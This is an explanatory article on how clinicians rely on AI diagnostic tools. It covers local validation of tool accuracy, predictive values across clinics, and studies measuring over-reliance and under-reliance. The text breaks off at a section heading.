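# How clinicians should rely on AI diagnostic tools: training, disagreement procedures and liability

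## AI tools in diagnosis and what selective reliance means

An AI diagnostic tool is software that analyses a patient's scans, heart tracings, test results or notes and indicates what may be wrong, through an alert, a mark on an image, a risk score or a written answer. Developers build most of today's tools with machine learning, by fitting a statistical model to many past cases with a known diagnosis. A clinician usually still makes the final decision. Selective reliance means following the tool's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and patients do best when their clinicians do this.

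Use of AI in medicine has grown quickly, but the headline figures cover much more than diagnosis. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 81% reported "any awareness or use" of AI in their practice, compared with 38% in 2023. The AMA's press release describes all of the 81% as physicians who use AI, but 9% of respondents were included despite being unsure which AI uses their practice offers. The other 72% named at least one use, and this is probably the fairer figure to compare with the 38%, because the 2023 questionnaire had no "unsure" option. Only 17% said they use AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care.

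The other usual measure is the number of products on the market. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale in the United States, keeps a public list of those that use AI. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) cited the agency's figure of about 1,450 devices authorised since 1995. The FDA updated the list on 4 September, according to its log, *CDRH New* (2026), and The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,614 entries on the updated list. The agency finds devices mainly by searching their public summaries for AI-related terms, and it warns on the list's page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the list is not comprehensive. A peer-reviewed count, publicised by its lead author's company in *Three in Four FDA Authorizations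 of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), puts radiology's share at 76.5% of 1,430 records up to December 2025.

Authorisation is weak evidence that a device benefits patients. Most of these devices reached the market by a route that requires the maker to show substantial equivalence to a device already on sale. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the published literature for every AI device cleared up to early December 2025, and found three that had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

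### What the tools do

Some AI tools, called triage software, only reorder a radiologist's list of waiting scans, moving forward those that look urgent. The US regulation, as published by FindLaw, defines such software as a device that notifies a designated list of clinicians that a time-sensitive image awaits review, and that does not mark or highlight any location on the image. If the software misses an urgent scan, the scan keeps its ordinary place in the list and a radiologist still reads it, but later than if it had been flagged. A false alarm slightly delays other scans.

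Detection software marks locations. For example, some programs highlight suspicious areas on mammograms and chest X-rays, according to *Chapter 8. Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a text from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Other products help characterise a lesion, for instance as suspicious of cancer, and some do both. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* lists the separate US regulation for each type. In concurrent reading, the clinician sees the marks while still forming a first opinion.

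The same program can instead serve as a second reader. The clinician records an opinion first, then sees the output and may revise the opinion. Second reading differs from concurrent reading in when the advice appears, and the timing seems to matter. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, cites work on brain-bleed detection in which the software performed best as a second reader alongside radiologists. Breast screening programmes in which two people read every mammogram can also replace one of them with a tool. If the two readings disagree, a further reader or a panel settles the case, a step called arbitration.

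A few tools issue some results without a clinician looking at the case. Blake (2026) reports in the trade-news article *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that the breast-screening company Vara obtained European certification in September 2026 to report normal screening exams across 32 countries without direct review by a radiologist. A screening programme decides to rely on the tool for these exams once, when adopting it, and nobody weighs the advice case by case. The AMA takes the opposite position. Its 2026 policy, summarised in JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence*, is that AI systems in patient care should operate under physician oversight.

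Large language models, the newest of these tools, are programs trained on very large collections of text that generate written answers to free-text questions. A physician can describe a puzzling patient and ask what the illness might be. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports that the company behind OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service, estimates that 40% of US doctors use it daily. That looks high beside the AMA's finding that 39% use any AI tool, at any frequency, to summarise research. As of September 2026, The Medical Futurist had found no authorised device that uses generative AI, the broader technology that includes language models, and the FDA spent the late summer and early autumn collecting public comments on how to evaluate such products. The Congressional Research Service explains that US law also excludes from the definition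 of a device some software that gives recommendations to professionals, provided, among other conditions, that they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. A doctor may therefore be consulting a program whose accuracy the FDA has never examined.

### One CT scan, from scanner to report

Suppose a man who takes blood thinners falls at home and arrives at an emergency department confused. The physician suspects bleeding inside the skull and orders a CT scan of the head, which produces a stack of cross-sectional X-ray images. The hospital's network stores the images and sends a copy to a triage program. One such program is CuraRad-ICH (ICH stands for intracranial haemorrhage), which the FDA (2020) reviewed under the triage and notification regulation.

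The program typically computes a score for how strongly the images resemble past scans with bleeding. If the score is above a fixed threshold, the program notifies the radiologist on duty, who opens this scan ahead of the others. Formally, this advice concerns only the order of work, and the images carry no marks, so the radiologist has to search all of them. But the radiologist knows why the scan came up first, and that knowledge is hard to put aside when a small bright patch near the edge of the brain might be fresh blood or harmless calcium. The radiologist decides and signs the report. The emergency physician, who may never learn that a program was involved, acts on the report by calling a neurosurgeon and reversing the blood thinner, or by looking for another cause of the confusion.

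If the score falls below the threshold, the software issues no alert and the scan keeps its usual place in the queue. The radiologist who eventually opens it may know that the software did not flag it. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the name "AI Omission Trust" for the habit of taking a missing alert as positive evidence that the patient is safe. They give the example of a chest X-ray tool that detects 95% of lung nodules. If a patient's nodule is among the 5% it misses, the tool reports "no findings", the radiologist looks less hard, and the hospital's records later show an ordinary human miss with no trace of the software. This is a thought experiment in a conceptual paper, without measurements, but it identifies the absence of an alert as a form of advice that is easy to forget.

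If the software did detection instead of triage, the radiologist would see its advice as a mark on the images during the reading. If it did second reading, the advice would appear after the radiologist had recorded an opinion and before the final signature.

### The four outcomes

Whatever the role, the advice on a given scan is either right or wrong, and the clinician either follows it or rejects it.

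| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | The software flags a real bleed and the radiologist reports it | Under-reliance: the software flags a real bleed and the radiologist dismisses it as calcium |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: the software flags calcium and the radiologist reports a bleed, or the software flags nothing and the radiologist passes over a real bleed | The software flags calcium and the radiologist correctly reports no bleed |

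An override is any final decision that departs from the tool's advice, whether it corrects the tool's error or introduces a new one. Over-reliance comes from automation bias, which Karraz and Shahin describe as a mental shortcut in which the clinician substitutes the software's output for independent analysis. A missed bleed can kill the patient, so it is a more serious error than an unnecessary call to a neurosurgeon, which wastes time and may interrupt a treatment.

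A clinician can agree with a tool without relying on it. A radiologist who would have seen the bleed without the tool still falls in the top left cell, even though she didn't use the advice. This is one reason researchers like to record a clinician's opinion before showing the tool's output.

In a hypothetical set of 100 difficult head scans, a radiologist alone would be right on 85 and an AI tool on 90, with both wrong on the same 3. They would disagree on 19 scans, with the tool right on 12 and the radiologist on 7. A radiologist who always followed the tool would be right on 90 scans, one who always ignored it on 85, and one who always chose correctly between the two on 97. To do better than always following the tool, the radiologist would have to pick the right side in at least 13 of the 19 disagreements. That is demanding, because the radiologist's initial reading would be wrong on 12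 of them. This difficulty may help explain why an earlier analysis of 52 clinical studies, which Strong and colleagues cite, found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that full complementarity, where the pair does better than either alone, is uncommon.

### Accuracy, trust and two meanings of calibration

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom a tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Both are calculated from whether patients have the disease, which the clinician does not yet know and needs to infer from the tool's output. Positive predictive value is the share of the tool's positive results that are correct, and the false discovery rate is the share that are wrong. The false omission rate is the share of its negative results in which the disease is present.

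In a hypothetical set of 1,000 head scans, 100 have a bleed. A tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 90 of those 100 scans, along with 45 of the 900 without a bleed. Although the tool would be right on 94.5% of all scans, only 90 of its 135 flags would be correct, a positive predictive value of 67%. Of the 865 scans it does not flag, 10 would have a bleed, a false omission rate of a little over 1%.

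Strong and colleagues use "trust" to mean a willingness to accept vulnerability under uncertainty because of what one expects of the system's performance. Calibrated trust matches the tool's accuracy for the kind of case at hand. In the example, a clinician with calibrated trust would treat a flag as a serious but fallible warning and the absence of a flag as strong but incomplete reassurance. The clinician would also trust the tool less for patients on whom it does worse, such as those with recent brain surgery if testing had shown it to be less accurate for them. Karraz and Shahin define trust miscalibration as a mismatch, in either direction, between the clinician's confidence in the system and its actual reliability.

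Statisticians use "calibration" differently, to describe a model's probabilities. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the scans to which it assigns an 80% chance of bleeding should turn out to contain a bleed. A radiologist can have calibrated trust in a poorly calibrated model, such as one that attaches "95%" to findings that prove correct only 70% of the time, if the radiologist has learned to discount its figures. Conversely, a clinician may ignore a model whose probabilities are accurate. A well-calibrated model may also be useless. A program that assigned a 10% chance of bleeding to every one of the 1,000 scans above would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell one patient from another. Many triage tools show the clinician only a flag, with no probability.

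### When the patient comes to harm

Three legal terms recur when a decision a clinician makes with an AI tool goes wrong. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the careless person owed a duty, as a doctor does to a patient. Courts judge negligence against the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonable clinician in the same circumstances. Product liability is a maker's or seller's liability for harm caused by a defective product, and in many such claims the injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts in different countries apply these ideas to software differently, and the law remains partly unsettled. When the AMA asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it, clear liability frameworks ranked highest on average,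 and 31% put them first.

A court examines the case after the outcome is known, but the radiologist has to report on the bright patch now, using the images, the patient's history and perhaps some idea of how often the tool errs on similar patients. Even a radiologist whose trust in the tool was perfectly calibrated would know only that about one flag in three is false, not whether this one is. A repeat scan or an operation may settle the question days later, though some cases are never settled.

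## Checking how accurate a tool is in the hospital that will use it

Radiologists can calibrate their trust in a tool only if they know its error rate on their own hospital's patients and equipment. Measuring that rate at the hospital is called local validation. Without it, a radiologist can't know that, for example, about one flag in three is false.

Clinicians are unlikely to estimate this figure accurately from experience, because they see every false alarm but learn of a missed bleed only if they spot it themselves or the patient comes back. Some patients may go to another hospital instead.

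The developer's figure is a better starting point, but it comes from patients at other hospitals. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, found that the sensitivity of commercial brain-bleed tools was about 8 percentage points lower in real-world use than in benchmark tests, while specificity held up better. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of radiology tools, found roughly the reverse, with sensitivity usually dropping modestly and specificity and calibration often getting worse. So a hospital can't simply subtract a few points from the developer's figures, because it doesn't know which one to reduce.

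### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known example of a tool performing worse in hospitals than its developer reported is software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's electronic record. Epic Systems, a leading US supplier of electronic record systems, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies covering 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from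 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals.

At the University of Michigan, Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model in 2021 on 38,455 admissions, 6.6% of them with sepsis. Patel and colleagues report that, at the alert threshold used, sensitivity was 33% and positive predictive value 12%, so the model missed two in three cases and about seven in eight alerts were false. These figures also imply that a little over 5% of admissions without an alert had sepsis (the false omission rate), compared with 6.6% of all admissions, so doctors learned almost nothing from the absence of an alert.

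Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, roughly in line with Epic's own figure of 0.83 to 0.86. But the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases, possibly far fewer. Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

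### Running the test

The hospital starts by writing down the tool's intended use: which patients, which scans, and what the clinician will do with the output. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance* recommends explicit go/no-go thresholds. It makes sense to set these before the results come in, because people may later be tempted to judge the results acceptable.

Staff then collect local cases, ideally every eligible patient over some period, and record a reference diagnosis for each. This is the best available answer to whether the patient had the disease, and it is often the least reliable part of the check. Sepsis has no single definitive test, so Wong and colleagues counted patients who had signs of organ failure and for whom doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated would count as not having it.

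During the test, the tool runs silently, processing real cases without showing clinicians its output. This protects patients from an unproven tool and keeps its output from influencing the reference diagnosis. If a doctor responds to a sepsis alert by ordering cultures and antibiotics, the patient comes closer to meeting the study's definition of sepsis, and the alert looks more accurate than it was. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British tool that first ran silently, and the results were used to choose its settings. Hospitals mostly have to design silent trials themselves. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance on them.

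Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, silently tested a commercial program from Aidoc at Geneva University Hospitals. For three months the program analysed emergency head CTs of patients with a suspected bleed and sent its results to an archive that the radiologists could not open. Of 2,153 scans, 331 showed a bleed. The program's sensitivity was 84%, its specificity 94.4% and its positive predictive value 73%. Radiology residents, who are doctors still in specialist training, reached a sensitivity of 96.4% and a specificity of 99.6% on the same scans. The comparison probably overstates the residents' accuracy, because the reference diagnosis was a senior radiologist's final report, written after checking theirs. Even so, the program flagged six of the twelve bleeds that the residents missed.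 Pedrini and colleagues also tabulate five other studies of the same software, which found sensitivities from 68% to 92%.

An overall accuracy figure also doesn't show which kinds of cases a tool gets wrong. In Geneva the program caught 97.7% of cases with several types of bleeding but 58.5% of those with only a subdural haematoma (a collection of blood under the brain's outer covering). Many of the haematomas it missed were 2 to 5 mm thick. Sensitivity was 79% in patients aged 70 and over and 88% in those under 50, though the difference could be due to chance.

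A hospital with several scanners should probably break down its results by scanner, which the Geneva team did not do. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* found that accuracy varied between centres, and listed portable versus fixed machines, detector make and image processing among the possible causes. The study could not determine which of these was responsible.

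Next, the hospital sets the threshold, if the maker allows it to. A lower threshold detects more disease but produces more false alarms. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* cites studies in which thresholds chosen for reporting without a human gave sensitivities above 99% but specificities between 28% and 67%. That may suit a program used only to clear normal X-rays, but in an emergency department it could produce more false alarms than the radiologists can handle.

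A tool's accuracy can change after it goes live, a problem known as performance drift, so the hospital has to repeat the test, for example after a software update. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* describes a new version of a brain-bleed detection program that its developers had tuned to miss fewer bleeds, which also caused more false alarms. Radiologists relying on the old error rates would have trusted its flags too much.

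The mix of patients can change as well. If doctors start ordering head CTs more freely, bleeds become rarer among the scans and a larger share of flags is false, even if the software hasn't changed. Staff can watch for problems by tracking the share of cases flagged each month, which doesn't require a reference diagnosis. A sudden shift is a good reason to test the tool again, though it doesn't show what has gone wrong.

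### The same tool in two clinics

Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A health system uses it in a screening clinic, where 0.6% of patients have the disease, and in a referral clinic, where 10% do.

| Per 10,000 patients | Screening clinic (0.6%) | Referral clinic (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, disease present | 54 | 900 |
| Flagged, disease absent | 994 | 900 |
| Not flagged, disease present | 6 | 100 |
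| Not flagged, disease absent | 8,946 | 8,100 |
| Positive predictive value | 54 of 1,048, or 5% | 900 of 1,800, or 50% |
| False omission rate | 6 of 8,952, or 0.07% | 100 of 8,200, or 1.2% |

The calculation is quicker in odds. A flag multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), which here is 0.9/0.1, or 9. In the screening clinic, the odds rise from 6 to 994 before the flag to 54 to 994 after it, a probability of about 5%. Better specificity would help most there. Raising it to 99% would lift the positive predictive value to 35%, whereas raising sensitivity to 99% would leave it below 6%.

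Disease can be far more common in published test sets than in either clinic. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports that 62.7% of its patients had a bleed and warns that this may have inflated the positive predictive value. At that prevalence, 94% of the flags from the tool in the table would be correct.

Sensitivity and specificity often differ from one clinic to the next, although the table assumes they stay the same. Among the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, MetroHealth in Cleveland had the lowest sepsis rate, 1.8% after exclusions. Yet 20% of its alerts were correct, compared with 13% at Michigan, where the sepsis rate was 4.1%. MetroHealth's higher specificity, 96% compared with 83% at Michigan, more than made up for its lower prevalence.

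The Geneva results show something similar inside one hospital. Where doctors mainly suspected a bleed, the published figures imply that 79% of flags were correct and that about 1 unflagged scan in 20 contained a bleed. Where they mainly suspected a stroke from a blocked artery, 63% of flags were correct and about 1 unflagged scan in 165 contained a bleed. The last figure is rough because it rests on only four missed bleeds. Still, an unflagged scan was least reassuring where doctors mainly suspected a bleed.

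### What the tool's label should say

A single accuracy figure for both clinics would mislead the doctors in each. In the screening clinic, the label should state that about 1 flag in 20 is correct and that about 1 in 1,500 unflagged patients has the disease. A flag there is a reason for another test, but doctors would be wrong to tell the patient that she is probably ill. In the referral clinic, half the flags are correct and about 1 unflagged patient in 80 has the disease. A doctor there who has other grounds for suspicion should keep looking even if the tool does not flag the patient.

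The label should also give the software version, the threshold, the date of the test, the number of cases behind each figure and the groups in which the tool does worse. In Geneva, the label would include a warning about thin subdural bleeds. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, similarly advises hospitals to estimate local prevalence, report predictive values alongside sensitivity and specificity, and check vulnerable subgroups.

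Clinicians may not use the false omission rate even if it is printed on a tool's label. Karraz and Shahin predict that as clinicians come to trust a tool, they will be more falsely reassured when it gives no alert, even if they know its miss rate. The label also describes only the tool, so a hospital has to measure its clinicians' behaviour separately. If a case reaches court, jurors may hear the same error rates.

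### What US guidance asks, and how many hospitals test

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* is voluntary guidance published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, patient groups and companies. Under the guidance, a hospital should ask the vendor, before buying a tool, how the vendor tested it and looked for bias, and whether the vendor will validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. The hospital should also find out whether anyone has tested the tool on the populations the hospital serves, and make sure the tool is tuned or tested on local data.

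Once tools are installed, hospitals should check those that inform clinical decisions more often than administrative ones, according to Joint Commission and CHAI, and arrange for vendors to tell them about updates that might call for an extra check. The two organizations also recommend asking for a model card, a standard summary of a tool's testing, known risks and limits. A vendor can fill in most of the card, but a clinic's predictive values have to be calculated from its own patients' data. The guidance sets no minimum accuracy, sample size or testing interval, and hospitals may use monitoring that the vendor supplies.

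Two successors appeared in 2026. In May, CHAI (2026) released eight "playbooks" with baseline controls for areas such as risk assessment and the management of outside suppliers. In June, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification (Digital Health Insights, 2026), and in July the New Jersey network Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) announced that it was the first health system to earn it. One of the certification's five areas covers monitoring and validation. But according to the trade magazine 24x7, the Joint Commission certifies the organisation and does not validate individual tools, so a radiologist at a certified hospital still needs local accuracy figures for the tool she uses.

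*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2024 survey of US hospitals, about half of which responded. Among hospitals using predictive models, 82% said they had tested at least some for accuracy on their own data, and 71% had tested all or most. Another 15% did not know. The survey covered models linked to the electronic record, so it may leave out many imaging tools, and it did not record how many cases a hospital had used or what it had found. The share of clinicians who have a usable error rate is probably lower than these figures.

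### Small hospitals

Among independent hospitals, 41% had tested all or most of their models, compared with 76% of hospitals belonging to a larger system. Money also seems to matter, since Healthcare Dive reported that, in earlier data, hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test locally. Small hospitals may also have too few cases to measure a tool's accuracy precisely. At a prevalence of 0.6%, a clinic would have to follow 10,000 patients to find 60 with the disease. If the tool caught 54 of them, its true sensitivity could still plausibly be between 80% and 95%.

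A small hospital can run a cheaper check by testing the tool on 20 confirmed cases from its archive. A tool with 90% sensitivity would miss six or more of the 20 only about 1% of the time, so a result that bad would be strong evidence of a problem. The archive contains only cases that somebody found, so the tool will probably look somewhat better than it is. The check can reveal a gross failure, such as a tool that doesn't work with the hospital's scanner, but 20 cases are far too few to supply the figures for a label.

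For those, several hospitals could share a testing service and pool their cases. The gap between independent and system hospitals suggests that sharing helps, although systems also tend to have more money and staff. But a pooled average would not be enough. The nine sepsis results, which ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, came from hospitals in one network, and their average would have been too high for the hospitals at the bottom of that range and too low for those at the top. A shared service would have to report results separately for each hospital with enough cases, and group the rest by similar patients and equipment.

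The other reply is to make the vendor responsible for the test, since it has the engineers and knows the software. The vendor also has an interest in a good result, so the hospital should at least choose the cases and withhold the reference diagnoses until the tool has produced its output. Getting a vendor to agree may be harder. A CHAI presentation published by CHCANYS, New York's association of community health centres, lists limited negotiating power among such centres' problems, along with thin IT support and small compliance teams. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) includes sample contract wording that they can propose to a vendor. Without any test, a small hospital's clinicians have only the developer's accuracy figure, and the hospital may be sued for choosing a tool badly.

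## Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

A hospital that has tested its tool knows how often the advice is wrong, but not how its clinicians respond to wrong advice. To measure this, staff need archived cases with a reliable reference diagnosis, including many that the tool got wrong. A clinician reads each case and records a diagnosis, then sees the tool's advice and records a final diagnosis.

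Staff can then calculate the over-reliance rate, which is the share of wrong advice that the clinician accepts, and the under-reliance rate, which is the share of correct advice that the clinician rejects. A hospital has to report both, because a clinician can get the over-reliance rate to zero by rejecting all advice, or the under-reliance rate to zero by accepting all of it.

### Three clinicians and 200 cases

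Suppose a tool gives advice on 200 cases and is right on 160 of them. Clinicians A, B and C each read all 200.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 160) | 152 | 144 | 100 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 40) | 30 | 12 | 4 |
| Overall agreement with the tool | 91% | 78% | 52% |
| Over-reliance rate | 75% | 30% | 10% |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 10% | 37.5% |
| Correct final diagnoses | 162 (81%) | 172 (86%) | 136 (68%) |

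The tool alone scores 80%. Clinician A agrees with it most often but scores only one point higher, because A accepts three quarters of its mistakes. Clinician C catches nearly all of the mistakes but also rejects 60 correct suggestions, so C would score higher by always following the tool. A clinician outscores the tool only if her correct overrides outnumber her mistaken ones, as B's do by 28 to 16.

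The last row is correct only if every override of wrong advice leads to the right diagnosis. This is always true when there are only two possible answers, such as bleed or no bleed. With more than two, a clinician can reject one wrong diagnosis and choose another. If B did this in half of the 28 cases, B would make 158 correct diagnoses, slightly fewer than the tool.

The scores also weight all errors equally, although a missed bleed is worse than a false alarm. Calculating the two rates separately for flagged and unflagged cases would show which kind of error a clinician tends to fail to catch.

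B's first opinions would show how much difference the advice made. Suppose each case has only two possible answers, and B's first opinion was right on 130 of the 160 cases that the tool got right and on 32 of the 40 that it got wrong, or 81% overall. After seeing the advice, B corrected 14 wrong answers and abandoned 4 right ones, a net gain of 10 cases. B accepted 12 wrong suggestions, but in 8 of those cases B had made the same mistake before seeing the advice.

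Studies can't make this distinction unless they record the clinician's opinion before showing the AI's advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with residents, counted automation bias whenever a resident's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. By that rule, all 12 of B's errors would count as automation bias, though the advice changed B's mind in only 4.

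Asking clinicians for a first opinion may make them less willing to change their answer, though, so the results may not apply to concurrent reading. Many researchers instead use a crossover design, as Strong and colleagues describe. Clinicians read the same cases with and without the tool, with a gap between readings so that they forget the cases.

If clinicians give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, researchers can also measure how far the advice moves them. The weight of advice is the change in the clinician's estimate divided by the gap between the clinician's first estimate and the tool's. A radiologist who starts at 30%, sees 80% from the tool and ends at 45% has moved 15 points across a 50-point gap, a weight of 0.3. Whether 0.3 is too low depends on how accurate the tool is compared with the radiologist.

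### Why trust questionnaires mislead

Researchers often ask clinicians how much they trust a tool instead of measuring how they use it. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 57 measured trust, and 41 of those used self-reports. Fewer looked at behaviour, and even fewer measured calibration.

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) collected both ratings and decisions from 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians recruited through a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases and accepted or rejected the diagnosis and recommendation that the language model GPT-4 had written for each. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the 21 GPT-4 answers wrong.

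Participants rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than correct ones on a seven-point trust scale, after adjustment for other factors, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748) and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones. A hospital that saw only these ratings might have concluded that its staff could tell good advice from bad and would act accordingly. Participants' general trust in AI, reported at the start, did not clearly predict their later trust ratings, let alone their decisions.

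These results are preliminary. Nobody independently checked the participants' credentials, and most nurses do not diagnose patients alone. The researchers also counted 50 missing answers, all from a group with a 45-second time limit, as rejections. Without those answers, participants accepted 52% of wrong advice and rejected 13% of right advice. Some participants may also have already agreed with the wrong advice they accepted, which the study could not detect because it did not record their initial opinions.

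In practice, clinicians may not simply accept or reject AI advice. Choudhury and colleagues cite work by Sivaraman and colleagues in which intensive-care clinicians often adopted parts of an AI treatment recommendation, rejected other parts or delayed acting on it. A study that allows only acceptance or rejection has to record such decisions as one or the other.

### Why agreement rates mislead

Hospitals can collect agreement rates from ordinary work, without a reference diagnosis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) did this by tracking 117,063 CT scans that 389 radiologists read for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, as a large academic health system introduced an AI tool. The tool moved scans with a suspected clot to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert with a heat map of the suspicious area.

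Radiologists agreed with 84% of the tool's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of positive results in the first year and 12% by the second. The researchers could not tell whether the radiologists had learned that positive results were usually right or had begun to defer to the tool without checking.

The radiologists' 84% acceptance rate could be too high or too low, depending on how many of the alerts were correct. If 95% were correct, the radiologists rejected at least 11 correct alerts out of every 100 they received. If only 60% were correct, they accepted at least 24 false alerts out of every 100.

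The same agreement rate can also come from very different ways of working. Radiologists who hovered their cursor over about 8% of alerts and those who hovered over about 45% both agreed with 81% of the tool's positive results. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who hovered least were bypassing the tool and those who hovered most were checking it.

Later scans settle only a few disagreements, because just 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. Among those whose radiologist had diagnosed a clot against the tool's advice, 54% of the later scans showed no clot according to either the tool or the radiologist. The radiologist could have been wrong the first time, or treatment could have cleared the clot.

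### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on over-reliance in radiology. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. They saw suggested categories that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

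| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures show accuracy, so subtracting 19.8% from 100% doesn't give an over-reliance rate. A radiologist who gave a wrong category may have followed the suggestion or chosen a different wrong category. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, rather than readings with and without suggestions, so it does not show how many of these errors the radiologists would have made alone.

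Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, did include decisions made without AI. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. These clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Miliard reports in *JAMA research* that each clinician saw two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one.

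Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. The standard model's predictions raised this by 2.9 points, while the biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, to 61.7%. This drop is much smaller than the drop of about 60 points among Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists, but the two studies used different baselines. Jabbour and colleagues measured the drop from unaided accuracy, whereas Dratsch and colleagues measured it from accuracy with correct advice, which may have been higher than the radiologists could manage alone.

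Jabbour and colleagues also tested whether explanations help clinicians spot a biased model. About half of the participants saw images highlighting the areas the model used. One model diagnosed pneumonia from signs of old age, such as bone density, and its explanation highlighted areas outside the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

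With explanations, the standard model improved clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 points instead of 2.9. But AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the biased model still reduced accuracy by about nine points, compared with about eleven without explanations. Clinicians may not have known what a reliable explanation should look like, or may not have examined the highlighted areas closely. Either way, a hospital can't assume that clinicians will catch a tool's errors because the tool highlights the areas it used.

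Clinicians can also over-rely on a tool when it marks nothing. In an eye-tracking experiment described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer, and they fixated less often and for less time. This fits Karraz and Shahin's prediction that clinicians search less carefully when a tool gives no alert.

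### Right advice that clinicians do not use

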